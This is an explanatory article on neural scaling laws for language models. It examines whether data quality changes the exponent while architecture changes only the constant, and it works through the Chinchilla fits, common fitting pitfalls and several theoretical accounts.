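# Does data quality change the exponent of neural scaling laws while architecture only changes the constant?

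## What are the exponent and the constant in a scaling law?

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of data it learns from, and the amount of computation used to train it. In language models the error falls smoothly as these quantities grow, so developers fit a law to small training runs and use it to plan large ones. Forecasters extend the same curves to estimate what future systems will do. A scaling law contains exponents, which set how fast the error falls with scale, and coefficients (often called "constants"), which set how high the curve lies. A common claim is that a better network design lowers only the constant, while better training data improves the exponent. If so, the benefit of good data grows with scale, while the benefit of good design stays the same size.

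### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model learns by predicting text, which is first split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured on text held out from training, so a lower loss means better predictions. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

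N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. C is the training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

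A power law has the form y = a·x^(−b), where a is the constant and b is the exponent. Every doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, 2^(−b). On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −b. Changing a moves the line up or down, and changing b changes its slope. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that if y approaches a floor above zero, the line is straight only after the floor is subtracted. The text treats a scaling law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

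### The parametric law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made scaling laws a planning tool for language models. They trained transformers, the network design behind most large language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only the number of parameters N limited performance, the loss fell as N^(−0.076), so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. When the amount of data D was the limit, the loss fell as D^(−0.095), and when compute C was allocated optimally, it fell as C^(−0.050). At a fixed parameter count, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. This early result weakly supports the claim that architecture changes only the constant. The support is weak because wide and deep transformers are versions of the same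 design.

Kaplan's formulas had no floor, so they implied that the loss would go to zero with unlimited scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that includes one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which corresponds to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for an ideal predictor. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even if the network is perfectly trained. The third is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The exponents are α and β, and the coefficients are A and B. The reducible loss, L − E, is the part that more scale can remove.

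The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With unrounded exponents, the formula gives Gopher a reducible loss of 0.27 nats, of which 0.05 comes from limited size and 0.22 from limited data. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.14, which add up to 0.23. Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, and Chinchilla did beat it on nearly every evaluation.

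These numbers date from 2022 and describe one laboratory's models and text. They also contain errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Rounding added to the error, since writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The correction changed the numbers but kept the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the full Chinchilla dataset well, but predicts poorly when fitted to the runs that used less compute and tested on runs with up to 50 times more. The Chinchilla values serve below as a worked example, not as a description of current models.

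### From two exponents to one

A developer with a fixed budget C has to choose between a larger model and more tokens, since D = C/(6N). Raising N shrinks the size term and swells the data term. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives the best balance:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Solving this for N, and then for D, gives

N_opt ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

These two powers are the allocation exponents. They tell a developer how to divide a growing budget, and they add up to one. Putting N_opt and D_opt back into the loss formula makes both reducible terms fall at the same rate, so that the best achievable loss is

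L_opt − E = K · C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Here γ is the compute exponent, which measures how fast reducible loss falls as compute grows, provided parameters and data stay in optimal balance. The coefficient K depends on A, B, α and β. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives all three expressions.

| | Published fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
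| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α (parameters) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Allocation exponent for N | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Allocation exponent for D | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Compute exponent γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |

The compute exponent γ is always smaller than α and β, because extra compute has to be split between parameters and tokens. It also responds weakly to a change in either one. With the 2022 values, a small change in β changes γ by only about three tenths as much, so raising β from 0.285 to 0.321 raises γ by just 0.01. A data exponent that looks much better can therefore make only a modest difference to a developer who scales model and data together.

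Allocation exponents are easy to confuse with the compute exponent, partly because the best-known dispute in the field was about allocation. Kaplan's team had N_opt growing as C^0.73, so ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and tokens should both grow roughly as C^0.5, or about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and using small models, where that omission matters. When they simulated Hoffmann's Chinchilla law under those conditions, they got a model-size exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. The allocation exponents don't determine how fast the loss falls with compute, because swapping α and β would change them but leave the compute exponent γ the same.

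The same algebra gives the best number of tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that D_opt/N_opt scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), which is nearly constant when α and β are nearly equal. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this result. Besiroglu and colleagues recover about 20 from their refit, whereas the fitted values published in 2022 imply about 70. The rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train models far past this ratio, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use. If α equals β, training at a different fixed ratio raises the coefficient K but does not change the compute exponent.

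### What a lower constant and a higher exponent are worth

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, since an improvement of 0.02 nats may take little extra compute at one scale and a great deal at another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert improvements into compute instead. If an improved recipe uses compute C, and they estimate that the old recipe would need compute C′ to match its performance, they call the ratio C′/C the compute-equivalent gain. They devised this measure for techniques that developers apply after training, but it works equally well for architectures and datasets.

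Suppose the reducible loss of an old recipe is proportional to C^(−0.15), close to the 2022 Chinchilla value. Ten times the compute then removes 29% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 100 times the compute. We can compare two improvements that leave the irreducible loss unchanged.

To match an improvement that cuts the coefficient by 10%, the old recipe needs 0.9^(−1/0.15), or about 2.0, times as much compute. This factor doesn't depend on the budget C, so the improvement is equivalent to doubling compute for both a student's experiment and the largest training run.

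The other change raises the exponent from 0.15 to 0.16. The old and new curves meet at 10¹⁹ operations, so there is no gain at that budget. Above it, the compute-equivalent gain is (C/10¹⁹)^(0.01/0.15). At 10²⁵ operations, this gain is about 2.5, and the reducible loss is 13% lower than under the old recipe.

| Training compute (operations) | Gain from a 10% lower coefficient | Gain from an exponent of 0.16 |
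|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2.0× | 0.7× |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.0× | 1.0× |
| 10²² | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| 10²⁵ | 2.0× | 2.5× |
| 10²⁷ | 2.0× | 3.4× |

The gain from a lower coefficient is scale-invariant, while the gain from a steeper curve is scale-dependent. The loss curves of the two improved recipes meet at about 4 × 10²³ operations, and the ranking of the recipes reverses at this crossover. A comparison at 10²¹ operations would therefore favor the recipe with the lower coefficient, which would be the wrong choice for a run at 10²⁵. Below 10¹⁹, the recipe with the steeper curve looks like a mistake because it needs more compute than the old recipe to reach the same loss.

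A compute-equivalent gain measured at one budget cannot distinguish these cases. The post *pretraining progress is mostly data*, for instance, describes an experiment that paired model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Judged by scores on simple benchmarks at 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data was worth 12.0 times the compute and the newer model recipes 3.7 times. Either gain could grow, shrink or stay the same at a budget a million times larger, and the post leaves that question to future work. The choice of baseline also matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that when gains depend on scale, the same series of improvements can look unlimited against one reference model and non-existent against another.

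Changes that act only through data can be measured in effective tokens, the number of tokens from a reference dataset that would give the same loss as the tokens actually used. Under the 2022 fit, a dataset that lowers B by 10% makes each token worth about 1.45 reference tokens, however many tokens there are. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of machine translation, uses the term "scaling penalty" for this kind of difference, where a constant factor of extra data can make up for the worse recipe. If a dataset raises β instead, each of its tokens is worth more reference tokens the longer training goes on.

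### The claim, stated exactly

The claim combines two propositions, and either could be true without the other.

1. Architecture: with the training data held fixed, a change of architecture alters the coefficients A and B and leaves the exponents α and β unchanged.
2. Data: with the architecture held fixed, a change in the quality of the training data alters α or β, whatever it also does to A and B.

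If architecture changes only the constant, every architectural gain is scale-invariant. The data proposition is only that data quality changes the exponents, while the popular version adds that better data makes them larger. An intervention could also raise β and lower α, leaving the compute exponent roughly unchanged.

In the abstract of *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that data quality changes the exponent. They credit earlier studies, a line of work that goes back to Hestness and colleagues (2017), with the finding that architecture changes only the constant. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) argues that power-law scaling is mainly a property of datasets, provided that the architecture is expressive enough. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) had already reported that switching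 datasets or adding noise strongly affects the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026) disagree, arguing in *Neural Scaling Universality* that data and architecture both change only the coefficients.

"Data quality" is a vague term. Much of the scaling literature leaves it out of the formula, while *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) represents it with a single parameter, Q. But the term covers at least four different properties. Data can be better because it contains less noise, such as garbled text or leftover page code, or because duplicate documents have been removed. It can also match the test more closely. In the experiment behind *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a collection rich in patents, legal opinions and program code did worse than an older set of ordinary web pages. The paper suggests that such material may help little with multiple-choice questions in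 everyday English. Finally, data can carry more information per token, as when a language model rewrites rambling pages in the style of a textbook. These properties may not all affect the same term of the law, and improving one can worsen another. For example, a strict filter removes noise but leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat the same documents many times.

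## How can a changed exponent be told from a changed constant?

To compare two recipes, a researcher trains a series of models with each, fits a scaling law to each series and compares the exponents. Each run yields only a total loss, so the researcher has to estimate the floor, the coefficients and the exponents together, and an error in one distorts the others.

### A wrong floor changes the slope

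Suppose the true law is L = E + K·C^(−γ), and an analyst subtracts a wrong floor E′ instead of E. The slope on the log-log plot is then

apparent slope = γ · (L − E)/(L − E′)

If γ = 0.15 and the true reducible loss at some budget is 0.5 nats, assuming a floor 0.2 nats too low makes the reducible loss appear to be 0.7 nats and the slope 0.15 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.11. A floor 0.2 nats too high makes the slope appear to be 0.25. The error also grows with scale. Once the true reducible loss has dropped to 0.2 nats, the floor that is too low reduces the apparent slope to 0.075, so the line bends and progress appears to slow.

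Leaving out the floor is the same mistake, with E′ set to 0. Kaplan's team did this, and one of their fits gave a compute exponent of 0.057, against 0.155 to 0.178 for the Chinchilla law. Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law under Kaplan's conditions and fitted a formula without a floor. They got 0.066 to 0.069, so most of the threefold gap between the two teams' exponents came from the analysis.

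The floor can also differ between training sets. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines it as the lowest loss that a model trained on a given dataset could reach on a given test set. If two datasets have the same exponent, 0.15, but floors of 1.7 and 1.8 nats, an analyst who subtracts 1.7 from both will find slopes of 0.15 and 0.125 where the true reducible loss is 0.5 nats, and will wrongly conclude that one dataset has the better exponent. Fitting a separate floor for each dataset avoids this error but adds a free parameter to each fit.

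### Exponents and coefficients trade off

The coefficient K is the reducible loss that the law predicts for a training run of a single arithmetic operation. Estimating K means extending the fitted line back some 20 orders of magnitude, so a small change in slope changes K a great deal. Suppose all the runs use between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations and follow an exponent of 0.15. A second law with an exponent of 0.16 and a coefficient 58% larger crosses the true one at 10²⁰. Within the range, the two differ by at most 2.3% of the reducible loss, which is about 0.01 nats when the reducible loss is 0.5. At 10²⁵ operations, the second law predicts 11% less reducible loss, a difference equivalent to slightly more than doubling compute.

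A changed exponent is easier to tell from a changed constant over a wider range. If each measurement of reducible loss is off by about 1%, and each slope comes from runs at the two ends of the range, the difference between two recipes' slopes has a standard error of 0.009 over one order of magnitude and 0.002 over four. Noise would therefore hide an exponent gain of 0.01 over one order of magnitude, but not over four. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the floor is known exactly.

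Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the predictions of nearly equal fits can differ. In an example with artificial data, two laws had fitting errors within 1% of the best possible, but at 300 times the fitted range, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. They then took four real sets of runs, including those behind Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3, and searched for laws that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure had returned. The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these differed by factors of 14 to 146. Those are extremes, and part of the spread arose because the standard procedure had not reached the best fit. Still, a single fitted exponent reported without its range is weak evidence about runs hundreds of times larger. Correlated parameters are also a concern in the data-quality fits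 of Ardalani and colleagues.

A close fit doesn't show which formula is right either. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variance in one large set of runs, and a formula in which the size and data terms interact explained 99.8%. Yet the Chinchilla formula's error was three times larger in extrapolation to bigger models. But at the most distant test points, the two formulas' errors were nearly equal.

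The layout of the runs matters as well, because many studies train every model at the same number of tokens per parameter. If D = kN throughout, the law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

When α equals β and every run has the same ratio k of tokens to parameters, the last two terms merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α, and no number of runs can show how much of that coefficient comes from model size and how much from data. Published values of α and β are close enough to make the problem serious. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models to study it (*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, 2026). On Wikipedia text, runs at twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter gave an allocation exponent of 0.36 for model size. A grid that varied model size and token count independently gave 0.68, but its fitted loss floor fell to zero,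 so that number isn't trustworthy either.

Across five text collections, the grid predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. The advantage is less certain at larger scale. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from other groups' published runs, grid-like subsets gave better predictions only about half the time. They recommend splitting the runs between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, researchers can detect a change in the compute exponent but cannot attribute it to β.

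### When does better data steepen the curve?

Suppose each token of an improved dataset is worth q tokens of a reference dataset. Then D improved tokens do the work of qD reference tokens, and the data term becomes

B/(qD)^β = (B·q^(−β))/D^β

If each improved token is worth q reference tokens, the exponent stays β and the coefficient is multiplied by q^(−β). With β = 0.285, data that is twice as good by this measure (q = 2) lowers the coefficient by 18%. A model trained on D improved tokens reaches the same loss as it would on qD reference tokens, which would take q times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore q at every budget, which makes it scale-invariant.

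The exponent changes only if q depends on D. If q grows as D^δ, the data term falls as D^(−β(1+δ)). Raising β from 0.285 to 0.321 requires δ = 0.126, so q must grow by a factor of 1.34 with every tenfold increase in tokens. If each token in a dataset is worth two reference tokens in a run of 10 billion tokens, it must be worth 4.8 in a run of 10 trillion. Returns must therefore diminish more slowly for the improved text than for the reference text.

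A temporary rise in q can look like a lasting change in the exponent. If q climbs from 1 to 2 between 1 billion and 100 billion tokens and then stays there, a fit confined to that range will give a β of about 0.33. In larger runs, β would return to 0.285. Conversely, q falls if training uses up a small, clean dataset and has to repeat it.

If label noise is random, q should stay constant, as Subramanyam and colleagues derive for simple statistical problems. When a fraction η of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, D noisy labels carry as much information as D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. With 10% flipped, a dataset of any size carries as much information as a clean one 64% as large. Their scaling law for language models applies the same idea by multiplying the data term by a power of the quality parameter Q. Because this formula allows quality to change only the coefficient, a good fit is not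 evidence that the exponent β stays fixed. Testing that would require comparing it with a fit in which β can vary with Q.

### The slope depends on the test text

Researchers often measure loss on text held out from the training set, which means that filtering the data also changes the test. Clean prose is easier to predict than garbled pages, so the loss can fall even if the model is no better. Testing every model on the same text solves that problem, but the choice of text still favors some datasets. A model trained on encyclopedia articles will probably beat one trained on forum posts when tested on encyclopedia articles, and lose when tested on forum posts. Neither result shows that one dataset is cleaner or more informative.

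The choice of test text can also change the exponent. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's training loss and its loss on other text are related by a power law, after a floor is subtracted from each. If this reducible loss falls as C^(−γ) on one text, and the reducible loss on another is proportional to the first raised to the power κ, then the second falls as C^(−κγ). With κ = 1.2, an exponent of 0.15 on one text becomes 0.18 on the other for the same models.

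*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) shows that the choice of test set can change where scaling curves cross. The study compared models that read tokens with models that read raw bytes, the units in which computers store text. At one compute budget, all five alternatives beat the standard token model on one validation set, but only one did on another, because the byte models' curves had not yet crossed the token model's there.

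*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a related problem with using scaling laws to choose training settings. The model's developers first fitted the laws to loss on held-out training documents, but the ranking of models by that loss agreed with their ranking on benchmarks only 42% of the time. Agreement rose to between 87% and 94% with validation sets of selected web pages, code and benchmark material. An exponent measured on held-out training text may therefore be a poor guide to a model's usefulness.

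Losses from recipes with different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) should be compared in bits per byte, because a tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions. The conversion divides the loss in nats per token by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) and by the average number of bytes per token. A loss of 2.8 nats with four-byte tokens is 1.01 bits per byte, while 3.2 nats with five-byte tokens is 0.92, so the model with the higher loss per token is the better predictor. Because the conversion multiplies the whole law by a constant, skipping it can produce a false difference in coefficients or floors, but not in correctly fitted exponents. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best number of bytes per parameter stays nearly constant across tokenizers, so bytes are also a better unit than tokens for the amount of training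 data.

### Badly tuned runs and the Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement

A scaling law should describe the lowest loss a recipe can reach at each scale. If the small models are badly tuned, their losses are too high and the line looks too steep. Suppose reducible loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 nats as compute grows a hundredfold, a slope of 0.15. If poor settings add 0.5 nats to the small run and nothing to the large one, the measured slope becomes 0.20.

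Errors of this size do occur. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues used more than 900 training runs to find out why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams had disagreed about how to allocate compute. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up on two collections of web text, then made corrections one after another. The table gives the allocation exponent for model size.

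| Set-up | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the operations in the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The output layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring it understates compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises gradually. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best training run for some small models. Kaplan's team also processed about half a million tokens per update, so small models on small budgets got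 only a few hundred updates.

Hoffmann's team had blamed the disagreement on learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction of the learning rate later in training. Porian and colleagues found that decay explained little, and they reached Hoffmann's exponent without it. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models to test their own explanation. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out those that encode the vocabulary. Changing the learning-rate schedule mattered much less. The two studies differ on warm-up, which Pearce and Song did not identify as a cause, but both attribute the disagreement mainly to measurement.

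These are allocation exponents, but the same faults affected the loss curve. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each cut the loss by up to 0.5 nats in Porian's smallest runs, but barely changed it in the largest. By chance, the inflated losses nearly cancelled the effect of the undercounted compute, so the flawed loss curve closely overlapped the corrected one. The benefit of learning-rate decay, however, grew with compute, and decay appeared to make the loss fall faster as compute increased. A training setting that is neither architecture nor data may therefore change the slope, so a comparison of datasets has to hold it fixed.

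The table is also relevant to the claim that data quality changes the exponent. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found an allocation exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2, higher than on its main dataset, and attributed the difference to better data. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on OpenWebText2, close to their result on RefinedWeb. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens. If they are right, DeepSeek's higher exponent came from the dataset's small size rather than its quality.

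### One set of runs, several data exponents

The Chinchilla data exponent moved a long way without any new training. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues raised it from 0.285 to 0.366. The original program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers very small. Yet for a model with one billion parameters, the two laws give similar losses, in nats:

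| Training tokens | 2022 fit (β = 0.285) | 2024 refit (β = 0.366) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.635 | 2.633 |
| 100 billion | 2.355 | 2.372 |
| 1 trillion | 2.210 | 2.259 |

The refit has a steeper data term, but its coefficient B is five times larger and its floor is 0.12 nats higher. At 10 billion tokens these differences almost cancel, and the two laws predict nearly the same loss. At a trillion tokens the refit predicts the worse loss despite its better exponent, because its floor is higher, so comparing exponents alone would give the wrong answer here.

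Besiroglu and colleagues estimated β at 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02, but this result depends on which runs they included. They left out five runs with unusually high losses and very little training data. When those runs are included, β rises to 0.45 and the estimate of B becomes 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, so the runs hardly constrain B. Liu and Gore dropped runs with too little data, fitted the same reconstructed losses with both exponents fixed at 1/3, and found good agreement. That is plausible, since 0.366 is less than two standard errors from 1/3. But it shows only that this dataset is compatible with 1/3, and a different dataset might not be.

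The advice on compute allocation is more reliable than estimates of β. The refit moved the allocation exponents by only 0.05, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that the advice still held when the analysis was deliberately altered. Refitting alone moved β by 0.08, so a difference of a few hundredths between two datasets is weak evidence that β changed unless both values come from the same procedure and their uncertainty is known.

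### What a convincing test needs

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to reproduce their conclusions. It offers a checklist for reporting, but warns that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. For the claim about data and architecture, a convincing test would have:

- Runs that span several orders of magnitude of compute, with settings tuned at each scale and token counts that vary independently of model size.
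- A joint fit of both recipes that gives the uncertainty of the difference between their exponents, and checks whether different coefficients and floors would explain the results equally well.
- A common test set, or preferably several, with losses in bits per byte if the tokenizers differ.
- A prediction, made in advance, of the loss of a much larger run left out of the fit. Porian and colleagues passed a modest version of this test with a model of 901 million parameters, at about three times the largest budget in their fit.

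## Why might the data set the exponent, and why might nothing change it?

Several theories of scaling laws attribute the exponents to the training data's dimension, to how often different skills come up in the data, or to how far apart related words lie in it. A rival theory attributes them to general properties of large neural networks and implies that the data hardly matters. Few of these theories were designed to address data cleaning, so many of the implications below for filtering and deduplication come from their formulas rather than from experiments.

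### The dimension of the data

A photograph may contain a million pixels, but photographs of faces differ mainly in a few respects, such as pose, lighting and expression. They therefore lie close to a low-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, within the space of possible images. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network divides this surface into small cells and fits a simple function in each.

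If the surface has dimension d, then N parameters can divide it into about N cells, each with a side proportional to N^(−1/d). Many networks build their output from linear pieces, and the error of a linear piece in approximating a smooth function is proportional to the square of the cell's side. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of that error, and so as the fourth power of the side. The reducible loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), which gives α ≈ 4/d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* extends the argument to data. The distance from a new example to the nearest of D training examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), so β is also inversely proportional to d.

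Under this theory, better data raises the exponent α only if the data has fewer dimensions. Raising α from 0.34 to 0.36 would mean lowering the dimension d from 11.8 to 11.1. A new architecture raises α only if it represents the same data in fewer dimensions, which Sharma and Kaplan expected the best architectures to do.

The formula works well where researchers control the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and 4/α closely followed the measured dimension. But the theory doesn't yet predict the exponent for text. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 inside a GPT-type model, while Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies 53. They explain the gap by treating 4/d as a lower bound on α, since a network can do better when the data has a simple structure. With d = 90, however, the bound is only 0.044, which almost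 any measured exponent would satisfy. Kaplan's exponent also came from a fit without a floor, and the Chinchilla value of 0.34 implies a dimension of about 12.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, adding random noise to the pixels of small photographs strongly affected the data exponent, but merging 100 image categories into broader ones did not. This may be because pixel noise adds directions in which images can vary, whereas merging categories leaves the images unchanged. In the same study, the exponent rose with the network's width up to a point, so architecture also had some effect.

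The theory implies that cleaning text steepens the curve if the garbage had added dimensions to the data. Randomly flipped labels changed only the coefficient in the simple problems that Subramanyam and colleagues analyzed. A garbled word in a training document is both kinds of noise, because it is a wrong label when the model has to predict it and a corrupted input when the model predicts the words that follow. A duplicate adds no new point to the surface, so if duplicates make up a fixed share of the dataset, removing them changes the coefficient but not β.

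### The frequency of skills

Another group of theories starts from the fact that some things come up in text far more often than others. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a learner that only memorizes. It answers correctly if and only if it has seen the item before, so its error rate is the chance that the next item is new. If there are finitely many items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples. But word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which frequency is a power of rank, and under that law the error falls as a power of the number of examples.

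Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced memorized items with skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a fact. They call these skills quanta because they assume that a model either has one or lacks it. The exponents follow in four steps:

1. The skill with rank k comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive number. A model without the skill pays the same extra loss each time.
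2. Training teaches the commonest skills first. After n skills, the reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the rarer ones. Summing k^(−(1+a)) over every k above n gives a total proportional to n^(−a).
3. If each skill takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/c skills. Its reducible loss falls as N^(−a), so α = a.
4. If learning a skill takes t examples, the rarest skill learned from D tokens is the one for which D·n^(−(1+a)) is proportional to t. This gives n ∝ (D/t)^(1/(1+a)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)), so β = a/(1+a).

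With a = 0.4, for example, α is 0.4 and β is 0.29. The derivation supports the claim that architecture changes only the constant. An architecture that stores each skill in fewer parameters lowers c, and one that learns each skill from fewer examples lowers t, but c and t affect only the coefficients.

A change to the data affects the exponent β only if it alters the frequencies of rare skills relative to common ones. If junk makes up a fixed share of the text, removing it makes every skill more common by the same factor, which changes only the coefficient. Suppose instead that the test text keeps its frequencies while the training frequencies become proportional to k^(−(1+a′)). The third step is unaffected, but the fourth now gives β = a/(1+a′). If a is 0.4, lowering a′ from 0.4 to 0.2 raises β from 0.29 to 0.33. Deduplication could raise β this way if the most repeated documents involve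 the most common skills. Training on text that has lost rare material, as synthetic text can, would lower β.

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of bits was odd or even, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. So the theory can be right for data with the structure it assumes.

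Michaud and colleagues have weaker evidence that text has this structure. For Pythia, a family of openly released language models, they measured a parameter exponent of 0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall as the power −1.083 of rank. They then grouped 10,000 tokens by how each token's loss would change the smallest model's parameters, assuming that tokens with similar effects rely on the same skill. Group sizes fell as about the power −1.24 of rank, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. Even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any a from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both the Pythia exponent and the Chinchilla value of 0.34.

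The formula also requires β to be smaller than α. With the 2022 Chinchilla value of α, it predicts a β of 0.25, somewhat below the published 0.285. In the 2024 refit, β is larger than α, so this version of the theory doesn't fit those values. One possible reason, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, is that the derivation treats size and data as separate limits, while larger networks learn more from the same data.

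Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, challenge the theory's use for language more directly. They studied artificial grammars in which symbols expand into other symbols over several levels, as a sentence expands into phrases and words. The frequencies of the rules at one level followed Zipf's law. When the task was to classify a whole sequence, the error fell with the exponent a/(1+a), as in Hutter's theory. For next-token prediction, the task of language models, they derived an exponent that depends on the grammar's layered structure and not on a. The rule frequencies affected only the finer shape of the curve. Real language is much messier than these grammars, but the result shows that Zipf's law in the data needn't determine the exponent of the loss.

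### The reach of context

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the distance between words rather than on frequency. A word can help predict another many tokens later, but the link between them weakens with distance, and a model can learn it only if it stands out from chance in the training data. More data therefore lets a model use words from further back.

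The theory needs two numbers, here called r and h to avoid a clash with the exponents of the scaling law. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−r). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its floor as n^(−h). In a dataset of D tokens, chance correlations have a size of about D^(−1/2). Real correlations exceed them up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2r)), which is the longest context the model can use. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss falls as

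D^(−h/(2r)), so that β = h/(2r)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured r and h for TinyStories (short stories written by language models) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles).

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, r | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Decay of uncertainty, h | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent, β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

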